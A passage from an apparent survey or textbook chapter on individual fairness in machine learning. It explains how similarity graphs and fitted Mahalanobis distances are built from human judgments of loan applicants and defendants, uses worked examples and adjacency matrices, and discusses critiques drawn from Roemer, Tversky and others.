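Under a majority vote, a pair gets a full edge if six people out of ten say yes, but no edge if only five do. Jung and colleagues instead weight each constraint by the share of the panel that wants it. In their example, half of a panel thinks an umpire should treat Serena Williams at least as well as James Blake, and 70% think he should treat her at least as well as John McEnroe. Suppose the umpire lets Williams off 50% of the time, Blake 80% and McEnroe 90%. She falls short of Blake by 0.3 and of McEnroe by 0.4, so the weighted total is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.43.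 Jung and colleagues divide this by the six ordered pairs that the panel saw, which gives about 0.072, and compare the result with a limit chosen in advance.

Weighting each edge by the share of respondents who support it preserves minority views that a majority vote would discard. But a system can then violate an edge that has little support with little penalty, so the people it joins may get no protection in practice. A weight of 0.5 can also mean either that the panel was split into two camps or that everybody was guessing. The share has to be calculated among only the respondents who judged the pair. If 43 students each judge different pairs and we divide by 43, every constraint gets a weight of about 0.02, even if everyone who saw the pair agreed.

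The other option is to keep a separate graph for each respondent, which reveals differences between respondents that a single pooled graph would hide. When Jung and colleagues enforced each student's answers separately, some students' answers reduced the system's accuracy far more than others'. Among students who had named about 16 pairs each, the systems' error rates varied by nearly 8 percentage points at the same level of strictness.

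Jung and colleagues also pooled all 1,432 constraints and let the program select which ones to violate. Its error rate matched the lowest achievable with no constraints, while it violated the average constraint by about 25%. They take this to mean that roughly a quarter of the constraints caused all the difficulty. But a program that drops the constraints that reduce accuracy most may drop the judgments that conflict most with the recorded outcomes. If those records are biased, the dropped judgments could be the ones the researcher needed the panel to provide.

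Shah fits a separate standard of similarity for each of the two defendant populations. When several standards apply at once, Shah regards how to reconcile them as a moral choice. A system could try to satisfy them all, but this can require much larger changes to people's scores than satisfying any one. In one of Shah's examples, four people have scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. One standard joins the first person to the second and the third to the fourth, and another joins only the second and third. Both allow the scores of joined people to differ by at most 1/6. Either standard can be satisfied alone without moving any score by more than 1/12. Satisfying both requires moving the scores at the two ends by 1/4, three times as far, because the edges now link all four people in a chain.

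With n people, satisfying every standard at once can require moving some score up to n − 1 times as far as the largest move any single standard requires. If a bank is unwilling to change scores that much, it has to decide whose edges to break. If it has kept the officers' graphs separate, it can at least count how many of each officer's edges it breaks.

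## Drawing the graph from the answers

Whether a researcher pools the officers' answers or keeps them separate, she needs a rule for turning them into edges. Lahoti and colleagues give one rule for each of three kinds of answer: a yes or no about a pair, membership in a class, and rank within a group. The rules produce different graphs for the same six loan applicants.

### Three rules for the same six people

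A program usually stores a graph as an adjacency matrix, a table with one row and one column per person. A cell contains 1 if an edge joins the two people and 0 otherwise. Edges have no direction, so each one appears twice, once on either side of the diagonal.

The first rule is to draw an edge between two people if the respondent says yes to the pair. The loan officer said yes to A–B, B–D and C–E:

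| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second rule is to draw an edge between two people if they belong to the same equivalence class, whatever groups they come from. If the officer makes one pile of A, B and D, another of C and E, and leaves F alone, the matrix gains an edge between A and D:

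| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third rule produces the between-group quantile graph. The researcher ranks each group separately, cuts each ranking into the same number of equal slices, called quantiles, and draws an edge between two people if they are in the same slice but in different groups. With three applicants in each group, we can cut the rankings into thirds:

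| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This rule never joins two people from the same group, so the nine cells among A, B and C are all 0, and so are the nine among D, E and F.

### How the number of slices changes the edges

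With larger groups, each slice contains several people. Suppose two groups have 100 members each and we cut both rankings into tenths. The top tenth of each group contains ten people, and joining each of them to all ten counterparts in the other group takes 10 × 10 = 100 edges. All ten slices together give 1,000 edges, a tenth of the 10,000 pairs that cross the groups. In general, cutting groups of n₁ and n₂ people into q slices gives a graph with n₁n₂/q edges.

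The rankings don't determine q, so the researcher has to choose it. The last column below shows how many edges the same 200 people would have if each slice were an equivalence class, which would also connect members of the same group within a slice.

| Slices | Edges between the groups | Edges per person | Largest difference in rank across an edge | Edges if each slice is a class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
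| 2 | 5,000 | 50 | 49 places | 9,900 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 20 | 19 places | 3,900 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 9 places | 1,900 |
| 20 | 500 | 5 | 4 places | 900 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | None | 100 |

With few slices, the graph joins people whom the respondent ranked far apart, but with many, it depends on fine distinctions that she may not be able to make reliably. The boundaries are arbitrary however many slices there are. With tenths, the person in 10th place in one group gets an edge to the person in 1st place in the other, but not to the person in 11th. A researcher could avoid this by joining people whose ranks differ by at most five places, which gives 1,070 edges for the same two groups.

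Ratings involve a similar choice. If we round average star ratings to whole stars, neighbourhoods with 3.6 and 4.4 stars share a class, while those with 3.4 and 3.6 don't. Rounding to half stars reverses both results. It is therefore better to keep the original ratings and ranks, not just the finished graph, so that others can redraw the edges with different boundaries and check whether the conclusions change.

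The quantile rule is equally demanding about the groups' overall treatment however many slices it uses. If a bank gives joined people exactly the same chance of a loan, everyone in a slice has the same chance. Each slice contains the same share of both groups, so the two groups' average chances must be equal. The number of slices only determines how finely the bank can distinguish between members of the same group.

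### "No" and "never asked"

The first matrix has 12 zeros above the diagonal, and each of them means that the officer said no, because she judged all 15 pairs. Suppose instead that she had judged only five pairs and had never seen F's profile. A researcher who wanted to keep track of this could use a question mark for the pairs she didn't judge:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
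| A | – | 1 | ? | 0 | ? | ? |
| B | 1 | – | ? | 1 | ? | ? |
| C | ? | ? | – | 0 | 1 | ? |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | – | ? | ? |
| E | ? | ? | 1 | ? | – | ? |
| F | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | – |

If we replaced every question mark with 0, we would get the first matrix again, and the ten pairs that nobody judged would look as if someone had answered no.

A program that only enforces edges can treat a "no" and an unjudged pair alike, since neither requires anything. The difference matters when the researcher wants to learn from the zeros. The officer said yes to three of the five pairs she saw, or 60%, but counting every zero as a no would give 20%. A program that predicts missing edges would make a worse mistake, because it would treat the ten unjudged pairs as noes and learn that F is similar to nobody.

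Salganik and colleagues start from a matrix with this problem. It contains a similarity for each observed pair and 0 for all others, so a 0 can mean either complete dissimilarity or no information. They therefore treat the known edges as positive examples and every other pair as unlabelled, which is called positive-unlabelled learning. This is sensible when nobody recorded the "no" answers. If a researcher has them, it would discard useful evidence, such as the officer's "no" to A and D.

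The simplest solution is a second matrix, with 1 for every pair that a respondent judged and 0 for the rest. For a panel, the researcher can store two counts per pair, such as six yeses out of ten answers, which also preserves the level of agreement. For piles and rankings, storing each person's class or rank is enough, with a blank for anyone the respondent didn't see.

Using a special number for missing answers is riskier. Lahoti and colleagues compared their method with others that can't use a graph. They gave those methods the star ratings as an extra column of data, with −1 for neighbourhoods that had no rating. Logistic regression, which they used to make the final predictions, treats −1 as an ordinary quantity, so it would place an unrated neighbourhood two stars below the worst possible rating.

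The quantile graph has another kind of zero because it never links two members of the same group, even if a respondent can barely tell them apart and ranks them next to each other. A program that learned from these zeros would be trained to treat people of the same group as never alike.

### The case for joining equal ranks

Lahoti and colleagues argue that prejudice against a group is less likely to distort rankings within it. For example, when the loan officers who allow only 20 points for a short record compare pairs, the resulting graph lacks both edges between the groups. But they still rank D above E and E above F, so their quantile graph is the same as a fair-minded officer's. This works only if the prejudice affects everyone in the group equally. If the officers particularly distrusted immigrants from D's country, they might rank D below E, and the quantile graph would be wrong too.

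The economist John Roemer also made a moral argument for the rule, well before fairness graphs existed. Roemer (2002), in *Equality of opportunity*, holds that people should answer for their effort but not for their circumstances. But circumstances also influence how much effort people make. Children at poorly funded schools, for example, tend to leave earlier. The spread of effort within a group is therefore a fact about the group, and no individual member is responsible for it. Roemer concludes that two people have tried equally hard if they rank equally in effort among people in their own circumstances.

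In his example, effort is spread evenly from 1 to 2 in an advantaged group and from 0.25 to 1.25 in a disadvantaged group. An effort of 1.25 is the highest in the disadvantaged group, but three quarters of the advantaged group try harder than that. A person in the advantaged group with an effort of 1.25 is therefore the equal of a person in the disadvantaged group with an effort of 0.5. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) brought this idea into algorithmic fairness, with an example that ranks applicants' years of education among others of the same gender. Lahoti and colleagues cite a closer precedent, a rule by Kearns, Roth and Wu. As *On Meritocracy in Optimal Set Selection* (2021) describes it, the rule ranks a person above someone in another group only if her percentile rank within her own group is higher than the other person's within theirs.

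A more practical argument is that the records may be wrong. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) considers two groups that reoffend equally often, but the police are much more likely to arrest members of one group for the same crime. That group has a higher recorded rate of reoffending, and a system trained on the records would probably learn to discriminate against it. Matching defendants by rank within their own groups would remove this error if the police treated everyone within a group alike.

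Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, describe two opposing assumptions about such records. "What you see is what you get" assumes that the data measure people's real suitability accurately. "We're all equal" assumes that groups hardly differ in real suitability, so any large gap in the data comes from biased measurement. "We're all equal" can also mean that the groups do differ, but for reasons outside their members' control that a decision should ignore. The quantile rule is defensible on either reading of "we're all equal", but it requires the groups to be equal at every quantile, not only on average. If both groups averaged 650 but one ranged from 550 to 750 and the other from 600 to 700, the rule would join a 750 to a 700 at the top.

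### The case against

The rule assumes that people with the same rank in their groups are equally deserving, which can be unfair to individuals if the groups really differ. Matching the six applicants by rank has the same effect as adding 100 points to D's credit score, 130 to E's and 110 to F's, the amounts by which they trail A, B and C. The officer believes that a short record accounts for only 60 points of each gap. If she is right, the edges join people who are still 40, 70 and 50 points apart after correcting for the short record.

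This affects C most. She and E are equally strong, at 650 after the allowance, but the quantile graph joins E to B, at 720, and C to F, at 600. A bank could lend to A, B, D and E, refuse C and F, and satisfy every edge, even though the officer judged C and E alike. Friedler and colleagues describe the same harm in general terms. When groups really differ and biased measurement exaggerates the difference, equalizing their outcomes discriminates against the stronger group, whose members get worse decisions than less able people in the other.

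In the COMPAS data that Lahoti and colleagues used, 55% of the African-American defendants were arrested again, compared with 41% of the others. Even if each group were ranked perfectly, with everyone who wasn't arrested again ahead of everyone who was, the quantile rule would pair a defendant who was arrested again with one who wasn't at 14% of the ranks. If the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, some or all of these mismatches may be errors in the records that the rule is right to ignore. If the records are accurate, the rule requires similar treatment for people whose risks differ. We can't tell from the ranking which is the case.

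Roemer's moral argument also has critics. *Roemer on Equality of Opportunity* (2001) objects that ranking within groups mixes up what people are responsible for with what they aren't whenever the two are correlated. If members of one group more often freely choose to work hard, comparing them only with each other removes the credit for that choice. Jenkins objects to any comparison of effort across people in radically unequal circumstances, and doubts that sorting people into types can control for their circumstances.

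Roemer accepts a version of this second point. No list of types includes every relevant circumstance, and whatever the list leaves out counts as effort. If we rank all immigrants together, for instance, a refugee who arrived with nothing is compared with the child of a diplomat, and her lower rank seems to reflect less effort. Lahoti and colleagues used only two groups for COMPAS, African-American defendants and everyone else, so their graph can't correct for any disadvantage of Hispanic defendants relative to white ones. Using more groups would help, but small groups make poor rankings because, for example, five people are too few to identify a top tenth.

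Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2021), in *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*, point out that ranking people within groups creates an "apples and oranges problem", because it provides no way to choose between the best apple and the best orange. Building a quantile graph means assuming that the two are equally good. They also argue that many decision-makers need to know people's actual qualifications. A bank, for example, can't stay in business by lending to people who would have repaid only in better circumstances. But they favour ranking within groups for university admission, since a university place is a chance to develop one's abilities, and the university shares the cost with the student.

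Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, recommends starting with the cause of the gap. An admissions panel that concludes adversity explains one group's lower SAT scores can adjust the scores to make up for it, but the panel has no such reason to adjust them if it concludes that the gap comes from personal choices. The quantile rule makes the extreme assumption that disadvantage or faulty measurement explains the whole gap. That assumption can be reasonable, particularly when the decision is meant to spread opportunity, but a researcher who uses the rule should present the assumption as her own and defend it. For loans, where the officer thinks about half of the gap is real, asking her about pairs would be better.

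### Where the 2019 graphs came from

Lahoti and colleagues tried each of their three rules on one dataset and did not ask anyone to judge a pair. They say the graphs for both real datasets use human judgments, but only the neighbourhood ratings are human judgments, and people wrote those for another purpose.

For the first rule, they generated 1,000 university applicants, 600 of them for training, in two groups of equal ability. The privileged group scored one standard deviation higher on average on measures like the SAT and extracurricular activities, because its members could pay for coaching and retake tests. In the simulated data, these applicants needed a combined score of 1 to succeed, while the others needed 0. The simulated judge consisted of two statistical models, one for each group. Each model was trained on its own group's results, so the judge could correct for the inflated scores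 automatically. Real respondents would have to know about the inflation and estimate its size.

For COMPAS, Lahoti and colleagues sorted the tool's scores separately for African-American and other defendants, then applied the quantile rule. A commercial algorithm whose workings are secret therefore took the place of the respondent. Using its scores only within each group removes any error that affects a whole group equally, but the graph still repeats any mistakes the algorithm makes in ranking defendants within a group. The dataset also has only ten possible scores for 8,803 defendants, so about 880 people share each score on average. Unless the quantile boundaries fall between two scores, a researcher must either separate people with identical scores or accept quantiles of unequal size. Lahoti and colleagues mention this problem as a technicality and leave it out of their definition.

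For the second rule, Lahoti and colleagues used residents' star ratings from the website Niche. Ratings were available for about 1,500 of the 1,993 communities in the dataset, so nearly 500 have no edges. They hope that averaging many reviews brings out a consensus among people with first-hand experience. But residents rate places where they live or used to live, so the averages for two communities usually come from different people, who may use the scale differently.

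They suspect that residents' good opinion of their own area biases the graph in favour of African-American neighbourhoods. That alone doesn't quite explain the effect, because if residents everywhere added half a star, equal ratings would stay equal and the edges would barely change. Residents' bias must be stronger in some places than in others. The five-star limit could cause this difference, since people can't overrate a neighbourhood that already deserves five stars. People in more dangerous areas may also get used to the danger and compare their street with the next one instead of with a distant suburb.

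The dataset labels 35% of the communities with a white majority as violent and 86% of the others, and Lahoti and colleagues found that the graph did not agree closely with these labels. Residents' optimism could be one reason for the mismatch. But if the police record more of the crime in some places than in others, the residents may be right and the labels wrong. In *Operationalizing Fairness for Responsible Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis that includes the same experiments, Lahoti (2021) adds that the experiments assume the people who judge fairness agree with each other, and calls for further work on that assumption. Average ratings can't test it, because a neighbourhood that every resident gives three stars gets the same edges as one that half the residents give one star and half give five.

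## Filling the gaps by fitting a distance

These graphs contain only people whom somebody has judged, but the bank also has to decide about applicants who arrive next week. One solution is to use a respondent's answers about a sample of people to estimate the distance the respondent seems to have in mind, and then draw an edge between any two people who are closer than some cut-off. This distance is d, the number that nobody could write down, but a program now estimates it from answers to easier questions.

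### A distance with adjustable weights

Most researchers who do this fit a Mahalanobis distance, a distance between feature vectors (lists of numbers describing people) in which a matrix sets how much each feature, and each combination of features, counts. The general formula is d(x, y)² = (x − y)ᵀ M (x − y), where M is the matrix. With two features, this becomes

d² = a·s² + 2b·s·r + c·r²

For loan applicants, s could be the difference in credit score and r the difference in record, counting a short record as 1 and a long one as 0. The weights a, b and c are the entries of M. If a and c are 1 and b is 0, the formula gives straight-line distance.

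The weights a = 0.0025, b = 0.15 and c = 9 express exactly the loan officer's rule, a 60-point allowance and a 20-point margin, with a cut-off at distance 1:

| Pair | s | r | a·s² | 2b·s·r | c·r² | d² | Edge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 20 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| B–D | 80 | −1 | 16 | −24 | 9 | 1 | Yes |
| C–E | 60 | −1 | 9 | −18 | 9 | 0 | Yes |
| A–D | 100 | −1 | 25 | −30 | 9 | 4 | No |
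| C–D | 10 | −1 | 0.25 | −3 | 9 | 6.25 | No |

The middle term adjusts for a short record. If b were 0, C and D would be closer than B and D whatever the other two weights were, because both pairs differ in record and C and D have the smaller gap in score. Some fitting programs can set all such combined weights to 0 to reduce computation, but the fitted distance then can't reflect that a low score means something different in one group than in another.

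Suppose G applies with a short record and a score of 660. The formula puts her at distance 0 from B and distance 1 from A and D, so she gets three edges without the officer seeing her profile.

The matrix has 3 weights for 2 features, 28 for 7, and 210 for 20. Tatli, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Metric Learning in an RKHS*, show that the number of triplet answers needed to fit such a matrix well grows roughly with the square of the number of features. That number doesn't depend on how many people the bank will have to compare, which is the main advantage of fitting a distance.

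### Pulling some pairs together and pushing others apart

To fit the weights from yes-or-no answers, a program shortens the distances between people the respondent finds alike and lengthens the others. It needs both kinds of answer, because it could fit any set of yeses by setting every weight to 0, which would make everybody alike.

Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, turn this into a statistical model that they call EXPLORE. It assumes that the probability of a yes is

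2 / (1 + e^(d²))

Two people at distance 0 always get a yes. At d² = 1 the probability of a yes is 54%, and at d² = 4 it is 4%. The program starts with some matrix and repeatedly adjusts it to make the observed answers more probable. After each step it corrects the matrix, if necessary, so that no squared distance is negative. Because the model allows for some surprising answers, one mistaken yes doesn't ruin the fit.

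Their other method, FACE, uses groups of people who are all alike, such as the piles from a sorting task. It finds the ways in which members of a group differ most from each other and then ignores those differences. For example, C and E differ by 60 points and a short record. If a program learns to ignore exactly that combination, it has learned the officer's allowance of 60 from a single pair. But if it starts from B and D, who differ by 80 points and a short record, it learns an allowance of 80, because it also ignores the 20 points that the officer merely tolerated. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore recommend FACE when the groups really are uniform and EXPLORE when the answers are noisy.

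Mukherjee and colleagues did not ask respondents about pairs in their experiments. In one experiment, they treated all popular baby names in New York City as alike, and paired positive words with negative ones as examples of things that are not alike. They then looked for seven unwanted associations in a program's representation of words, such as between African-American names and unpleasantness. With either method, five of the seven were no longer statistically significant, including some that had nothing to do with names. An association of mathematics with male words and art with female words remained, which they think they could fix by adding gendered words to the examples. A fitted distance can therefore extend a judgment to new cases, but not reliably to kinds of difference that the examples leave out.

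In the other experiment, they counted a man and a woman as alike if both earned more than $50,000 or both earned less, and any two people on opposite sides of that threshold as different. This is convenient, but it assumes that recorded incomes fairly show who is alike. A woman whose employer underpays her can count as different from an equally able man, and the distance is then fitted to keep them apart.

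Shah fitted distances to people's answers, using the majority's yes or no on 500 pairs from each of the two defendant populations. In the model, the probability of a yes is 73% at distance 0.8, 50% at the cut-off of 1, and 27% at 1.2. The matrix that defines the distance covers seven features, including age, sex, charge and earlier offences, so 500 answers had to determine 28 weights. Shah reports no test of how well the fitted distances predict the annotators' answers about new pairs.

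Triplets work in a similar way. If the officer says that F is more like E than like A, the program adjusts the weights until E is closer to F than A is. But such answers stay true if we double every distance, so a researcher still needs some yes-or-no answers to set the cut-off.

### Three methods on 200 defendants

Wang and colleagues compared three fitting methods on the risk ratings that their former jurors had given to 200 defendants:

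- Large Margin Nearest Neighbor (LMNN) moves each defendant closer to neighbours with the same rating and pushes defendants with other ratings out of the neighbourhood.
- Mahalanobis Metric for Clustering (MMC) treats every pair with equal ratings as similar and every other pair as dissimilar, and spreads the dissimilar pairs out while keeping the similar ones close.
- Least Squared-residual Metric Learning (LSML) uses triplets, which Wang and colleagues constructed from the ratings.

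They fitted each distance on 140 defendants, tested it on the other 60, and averaged the results over ten random splits. They compared the fitted distances with straight-line distance and a standard formula that corrects only for correlations between features.

In one test, a program predicted each new defendant's rating from the five nearest defendants. The fitted distances did slightly better than the two simple ones, but the choice of method made little difference, which surprised Wang and colleagues. The gains were clearer when they checked how often a distance put a triplet in the wrong order. This is to be expected, since a triplet test scores a distance on whether it gets the order of the ratings right.

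They also fitted LSML to the COMPAS tool's own scores, which run from 1 to 10. The table shows how often each distance put triplets in the wrong order. Guessing would be wrong 50% of the time.

| Score gap that test triplets had to exceed | Plain distance | Better of two fitted distances |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 38% |
| 2 | 40% | 37% |
| 4 | 35% | 30% |
| 6 | 31% | 29% |

The fitted distances bring gains of only two to five percentage points, which Wang and colleagues call a large margin, and each figure has a spread of about three to six points. More than a quarter of the triplets were in the wrong order even when the scores were far apart.

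It's also unclear whether a fitted distance is needed for ratings. If we know only that one defendant was rated 2 and another 4, the natural distance between them is the difference between their ratings. A researcher could predict each new defendant's rating with an ordinary regression and subtract one predicted rating from another. Wang and colleagues did not compare their methods with this simpler one.

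### Measuring from a few representatives

Ilvento doesn't assume a Mahalanobis distance or any other particular formula. The scheme, which is entirely theoretical, relies on an arbiter, a fair-minded person who is free of explicit biases, knows the subject and answers honestly. In the basic version she is also perfectly consistent and never changes her mind, and if there are several arbiters, they agree about everything. The scheme has five steps:

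1. Draw some people at random to serve as representatives.
2. Find everyone's distance from each representative with many triplet answers and a few numerical ones, using the ordering method described earlier.
3. To estimate how far apart two people are, take their distances from the same representative and subtract.
4. Repeat this for every representative and keep the largest result.
5. Train a program to place people whom the arbiter has never seen.

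The subtraction in step 3 can make two people look closer than they are, but never further apart. Suppose the officer's distance is the gap in points, after the allowance, divided by 200. If C is the representative, D and F are both at 0.25 from her, one above and one below, so the estimated distance between them is 0 when the real distance is 0.5. Adding A as a second representative fixes this, because D is at 0.2 from A and F is at 0.7, a difference of 0.5.

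Ilvento accepts errors of this kind because an underestimate only makes the fairness requirement stricter. But in a fairness graph, an underestimate creates a false edge. With only C as representative, the bank would have to treat D like F, although the officer thinks D is a much stronger applicant. Ilvento acknowledges a related problem: the finished estimate may place one person closer to a second than to a third when every arbiter said the opposite.

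Guaranteeing enough representatives can require many answers. In one of Ilvento's illustrations, 31% of the points each have at least 4% of all points within a distance of 0.1. The formula gives 156 as the number of randomly drawn representatives needed to be 95% sure that every point in that 31% has one close enough. Ordering 600 applicants by their similarity to each representative would take about 860,000 triplet answers, nearly five times the number of pairs of applicants. Ilvento stresses that these guarantees are conservative and suggests avoiding new representatives who are close to earlier ones, which should reduce the number needed.

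Step 5 breaks the distance into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a person is within 0.25 of C. For each representative and each of a few thresholds, a program learns to answer from the recorded features, using the people whom the arbiter has placed. A new applicant then gets whichever threshold fits most of the program's answers. The guarantee for new people depends on Ilvento's explicit assumption that, given enough examples, a program can learn to answer every one of these questions to any desired accuracy. This assumption may well fail if the arbiter considers something that the records leave out.

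The version of the scheme that lets the arbiter say a comparison is too close to call also allows small errors in her numerical answers. It needs fewer of those answers, because the program can stop distinguishing between people she can't tell apart, but the final distances are less accurate.

### Learning from unreliable triplets

Olson and colleagues need only triplet answers. They use the Bradley-Terry model of contests between two competitors to describe how often respondents make mistakes. Here, the contest is over which of two people is further from a given person. They assume that the true distance is a Mahalanobis distance and that only a few combinations of features matter.

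The natural approach is gradient descent, which changes the weights a little at a time in the direction that makes the answers more probable. It is sure to work quickly only if it starts near the right weights, so Olson and colleagues begin with a rough estimate.

For each person, say B, the answers form a tournament among everyone else, in which the person further from B wins each match. The program calculates how much time a random walk would spend with each person if it moved more often towards winners than losers. The walk would spend most time with the people furthest from B, so each person's share of the time gives an estimate of their distance from B. The program repeats this for everyone and finds the few combinations of features that best account for all the estimated distances. This starting estimate is called "spectral" because it uses the eigenvectors of a matrix. Gradient descent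 then improves it.

Olson and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the error in the matrix is at most a constant times

e^(−T) + 1/n

where T is the number of steps and n the number of people in the sample. The first part soon becomes negligible, since e^(−10) is already less than 0.00005. After that, doubling the number of people halves the bound. The proof doesn't give the constant, so a researcher can't use it to work out how accurate a particular survey will be.

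The bound also assumes that respondents answer a fixed share of all possible triplets, and doubling the number of people multiplies the number of triplets by about eight. The experiments with artificial data used 120 people with 20 features each, and the program received about half of all triplets, or roughly 840,000 answers. At 21 seconds per answer, one respondent would need about 4,900 hours to judge these triplets, compared with 42 hours to give a yes or no on every one of the 7,140 pairs. Tatli and colleagues' work suggests that far fewer triplets might be enough, but Olson and colleagues did not test their method with as few as a panel could realistically answer.

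Olson and colleagues simulated all the answers instead of collecting them from people. Some of the datasets describe real workers, credit card customers and patients, but for each dataset they generated a random matrix, treated it as the true distance, and simulated answers from it. The program's estimates quickly approached these matrices.

Olson and colleagues also trained systems to be fair according to the estimated distance and checked them against the true one. On an averaged measure of fairness, the two results differed by less than 1% in 13 of 14 settings and by 6% in the other. They differed more for the worst pairs. In one setting, the largest ratio of outcome gap to distance was 13.6 by the estimated distance but 26.1 by the true one, so anyone relying on the estimate would have thought the system about twice as fair as it was. Olson and colleagues point out that this ratio is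 unstable because a tiny error can change it greatly when two people are very similar, but very similar people are the ones individual fairness is meant to protect.

### Can one distance express what respondents mean?

Answers simulated from a Mahalanobis distance can't show whether people's judgments follow one. *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (2020) argues that people's judgments probably don't, and may not fit any distance.

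Psychologists have doubted for decades that people's similarity judgments behave like distances. A distance must be the same in both directions, and a route through a third point can never be shorter than the direct one. In 1977, Tversky questioned whether similarity judgments follow either rule. *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (2017) repeats the best-known example, that people find North Korea more similar to China than China to North Korea.

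These objections matter less for a fairness graph than they seem to. Whether B and D deserve similar treatment is the same question in either direction. And any set of yes-or-no answers fits some distance, provided nobody gives conflicting answers about the same pair. We can put every "yes" pair at distance 1 and every "no" pair at 1.5. Every detour is then at least 2, so none is shorter than the direct route. This works even for the officer who said yes to A–B and B–D but no to A–D. *Good Recognition is Non-Metric* (2013) notes that when only the order of the distances matters, adding a large enough constant to all of them makes them obey the rule about detours. The objection is more serious for Ilvento's scheme, which uses the arbiter's actual numbers and relies on that rule every time it subtracts.

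The more troublesome assumption is that a simple formula over the recorded features can reproduce people's answers. A Mahalanobis distance depends only on the differences between two people's features. For pairs of defendants who differ only in earlier convictions, it puts 0 and 2 convictions exactly as far apart as 10 and 12. Most respondents would probably see a bigger difference in the first pair.

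It also can't express some quite reasonable rules. Imagine a respondent who finds two defendants alike if they match in either age or number of convictions:

- The first pair has the same number of convictions but is 10 years apart in age, so she says yes.
- The second pair is the same age but 4 convictions apart, so she says yes.
- The third pair is 5 years and 2 convictions apart, so she says no.

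The differences in the third pair are the average of the differences in the other two. Under a Mahalanobis distance, the average of two differences is never longer than the longer of the two, so any weights that give the first two pairs an edge must also give the third pair one, however many answers are collected.

Some evidence suggests that people do judge this way. In *Similarity, separability, and the triangle inequality*, Tversky and Gati asked people about objects including house plants, parallelograms and simple drawings of faces. They proposed that when two objects differ in two separate respects, people find them more dissimilar than the single differences would predict. *Good Recognition is Non-Metric* summarizes their results as a statistically significant violation of the usual rules for distances. Nobody seems to have repeated this with defendants or loan applicants.

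A researcher can make the formula more flexible. For example, using the logarithm of one plus the number of convictions makes the step from 0 to 2 count for more than the step from 10 to 12. Tatli and colleagues apply a family of such transformations before fitting the distance, because they expect human judgments to depend on how features interact. But a more flexible distance generally needs more answers and is harder to inspect. A civil rights organisation could read a matrix with three entries and object that an allowance of 60 points is too small, but it would find that allowance much harder to locate in a neural network.

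A distance can only use the information in the records, so any two students with identical records are at distance 0 and get an edge. Ilvento gives the example of a student who took a year away from school. An arbiter who learned that one student had been ill and another suspended would not treat the two absences alike, but a program has to if the file only records a gap of a year. When arbiters agree and a program still can't learn their judgments, Ilvento suggests trying other methods, but also considering whether people should keep making the decisions.

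Fitting a single distance to a divided panel can also connect two people whom every panelist would leave unconnected. Suppose half of the loan officers allow 60 points for a short record, the other half allow nothing, and the fitted allowance is 30. An applicant with a long record and a score of 700 is then at distance 0 from one with a short record and a score of 670. Every officer thinks these two are 30 points apart, which is too far for an edge, but the officers disagree about which applicant is stronger. Tatli and colleagues mention research that first groups respondents with similar views and then fits a distance for each group, which would avoid this problem.

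Even a good matrix only works with the features it was fitted on. When training prediction systems, Shah kept the matrices from the survey but replaced two of the features, charge and sex, with two COMPAS scores. Shah says that the matrices then no longer represent what the annotators meant. A weight fitted to show how much a person's sex should count doesn't measure how much a risk score should count.

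The obvious way to check a fitted distance is to hold back some of the answers and see whether it predicts them. The held-back answers should cover many pairs of people from different groups and many pairs near the cut-off, since a distance can score well overall by separating only people who are very different. Shah's second survey could have provided such a check. In it, 60 people saw pairs of defendants that the fitted distances had classed as similar, and were asked only whether the gap between the two risk scores was acceptable. The instructions said that an earlier phase had "already confirmed" the similarity, although the annotators in that phase had probably never seen most of the pairs. A third option, "these two are not similar", would have let respondents reject incorrect edges.

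## What an edge requires, and how to measure it

Suppose the bank accepts all three of the loan officer's edges (A–B, B–D and C–E) and gives the six applicants these chances of a loan:

| Applicant | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a loan | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

B and D share an edge, but B's chance is 0.25 higher. Whether the bank has broken that edge depends on how large a gap still counts as treating two people alike, and the officer said "yes" without giving a number. Somebody has to choose a tolerance, the largest acceptable difference between the chances of two people joined by an edge. The bank has broken no edges if the tolerance is 0.3, but it has broken all three if the tolerance is 0.1, because A and B are 0.15 apart, and so are C and E.

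A tolerance of zero would also force A and D to get the same chance, against the officer's judgment, even though it may seem the most faithful reading of "alike". A small positive tolerance lets their chances differ.

### A limit for each pair and a limit for the average

Jung and colleagues use two allowances. They write each constraint for an ordered pair, as in their four-option format, so that (x, x′) means x′ must do at least as well as x:

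h(x) − h(x′) ≤ γ + α(x, x′)

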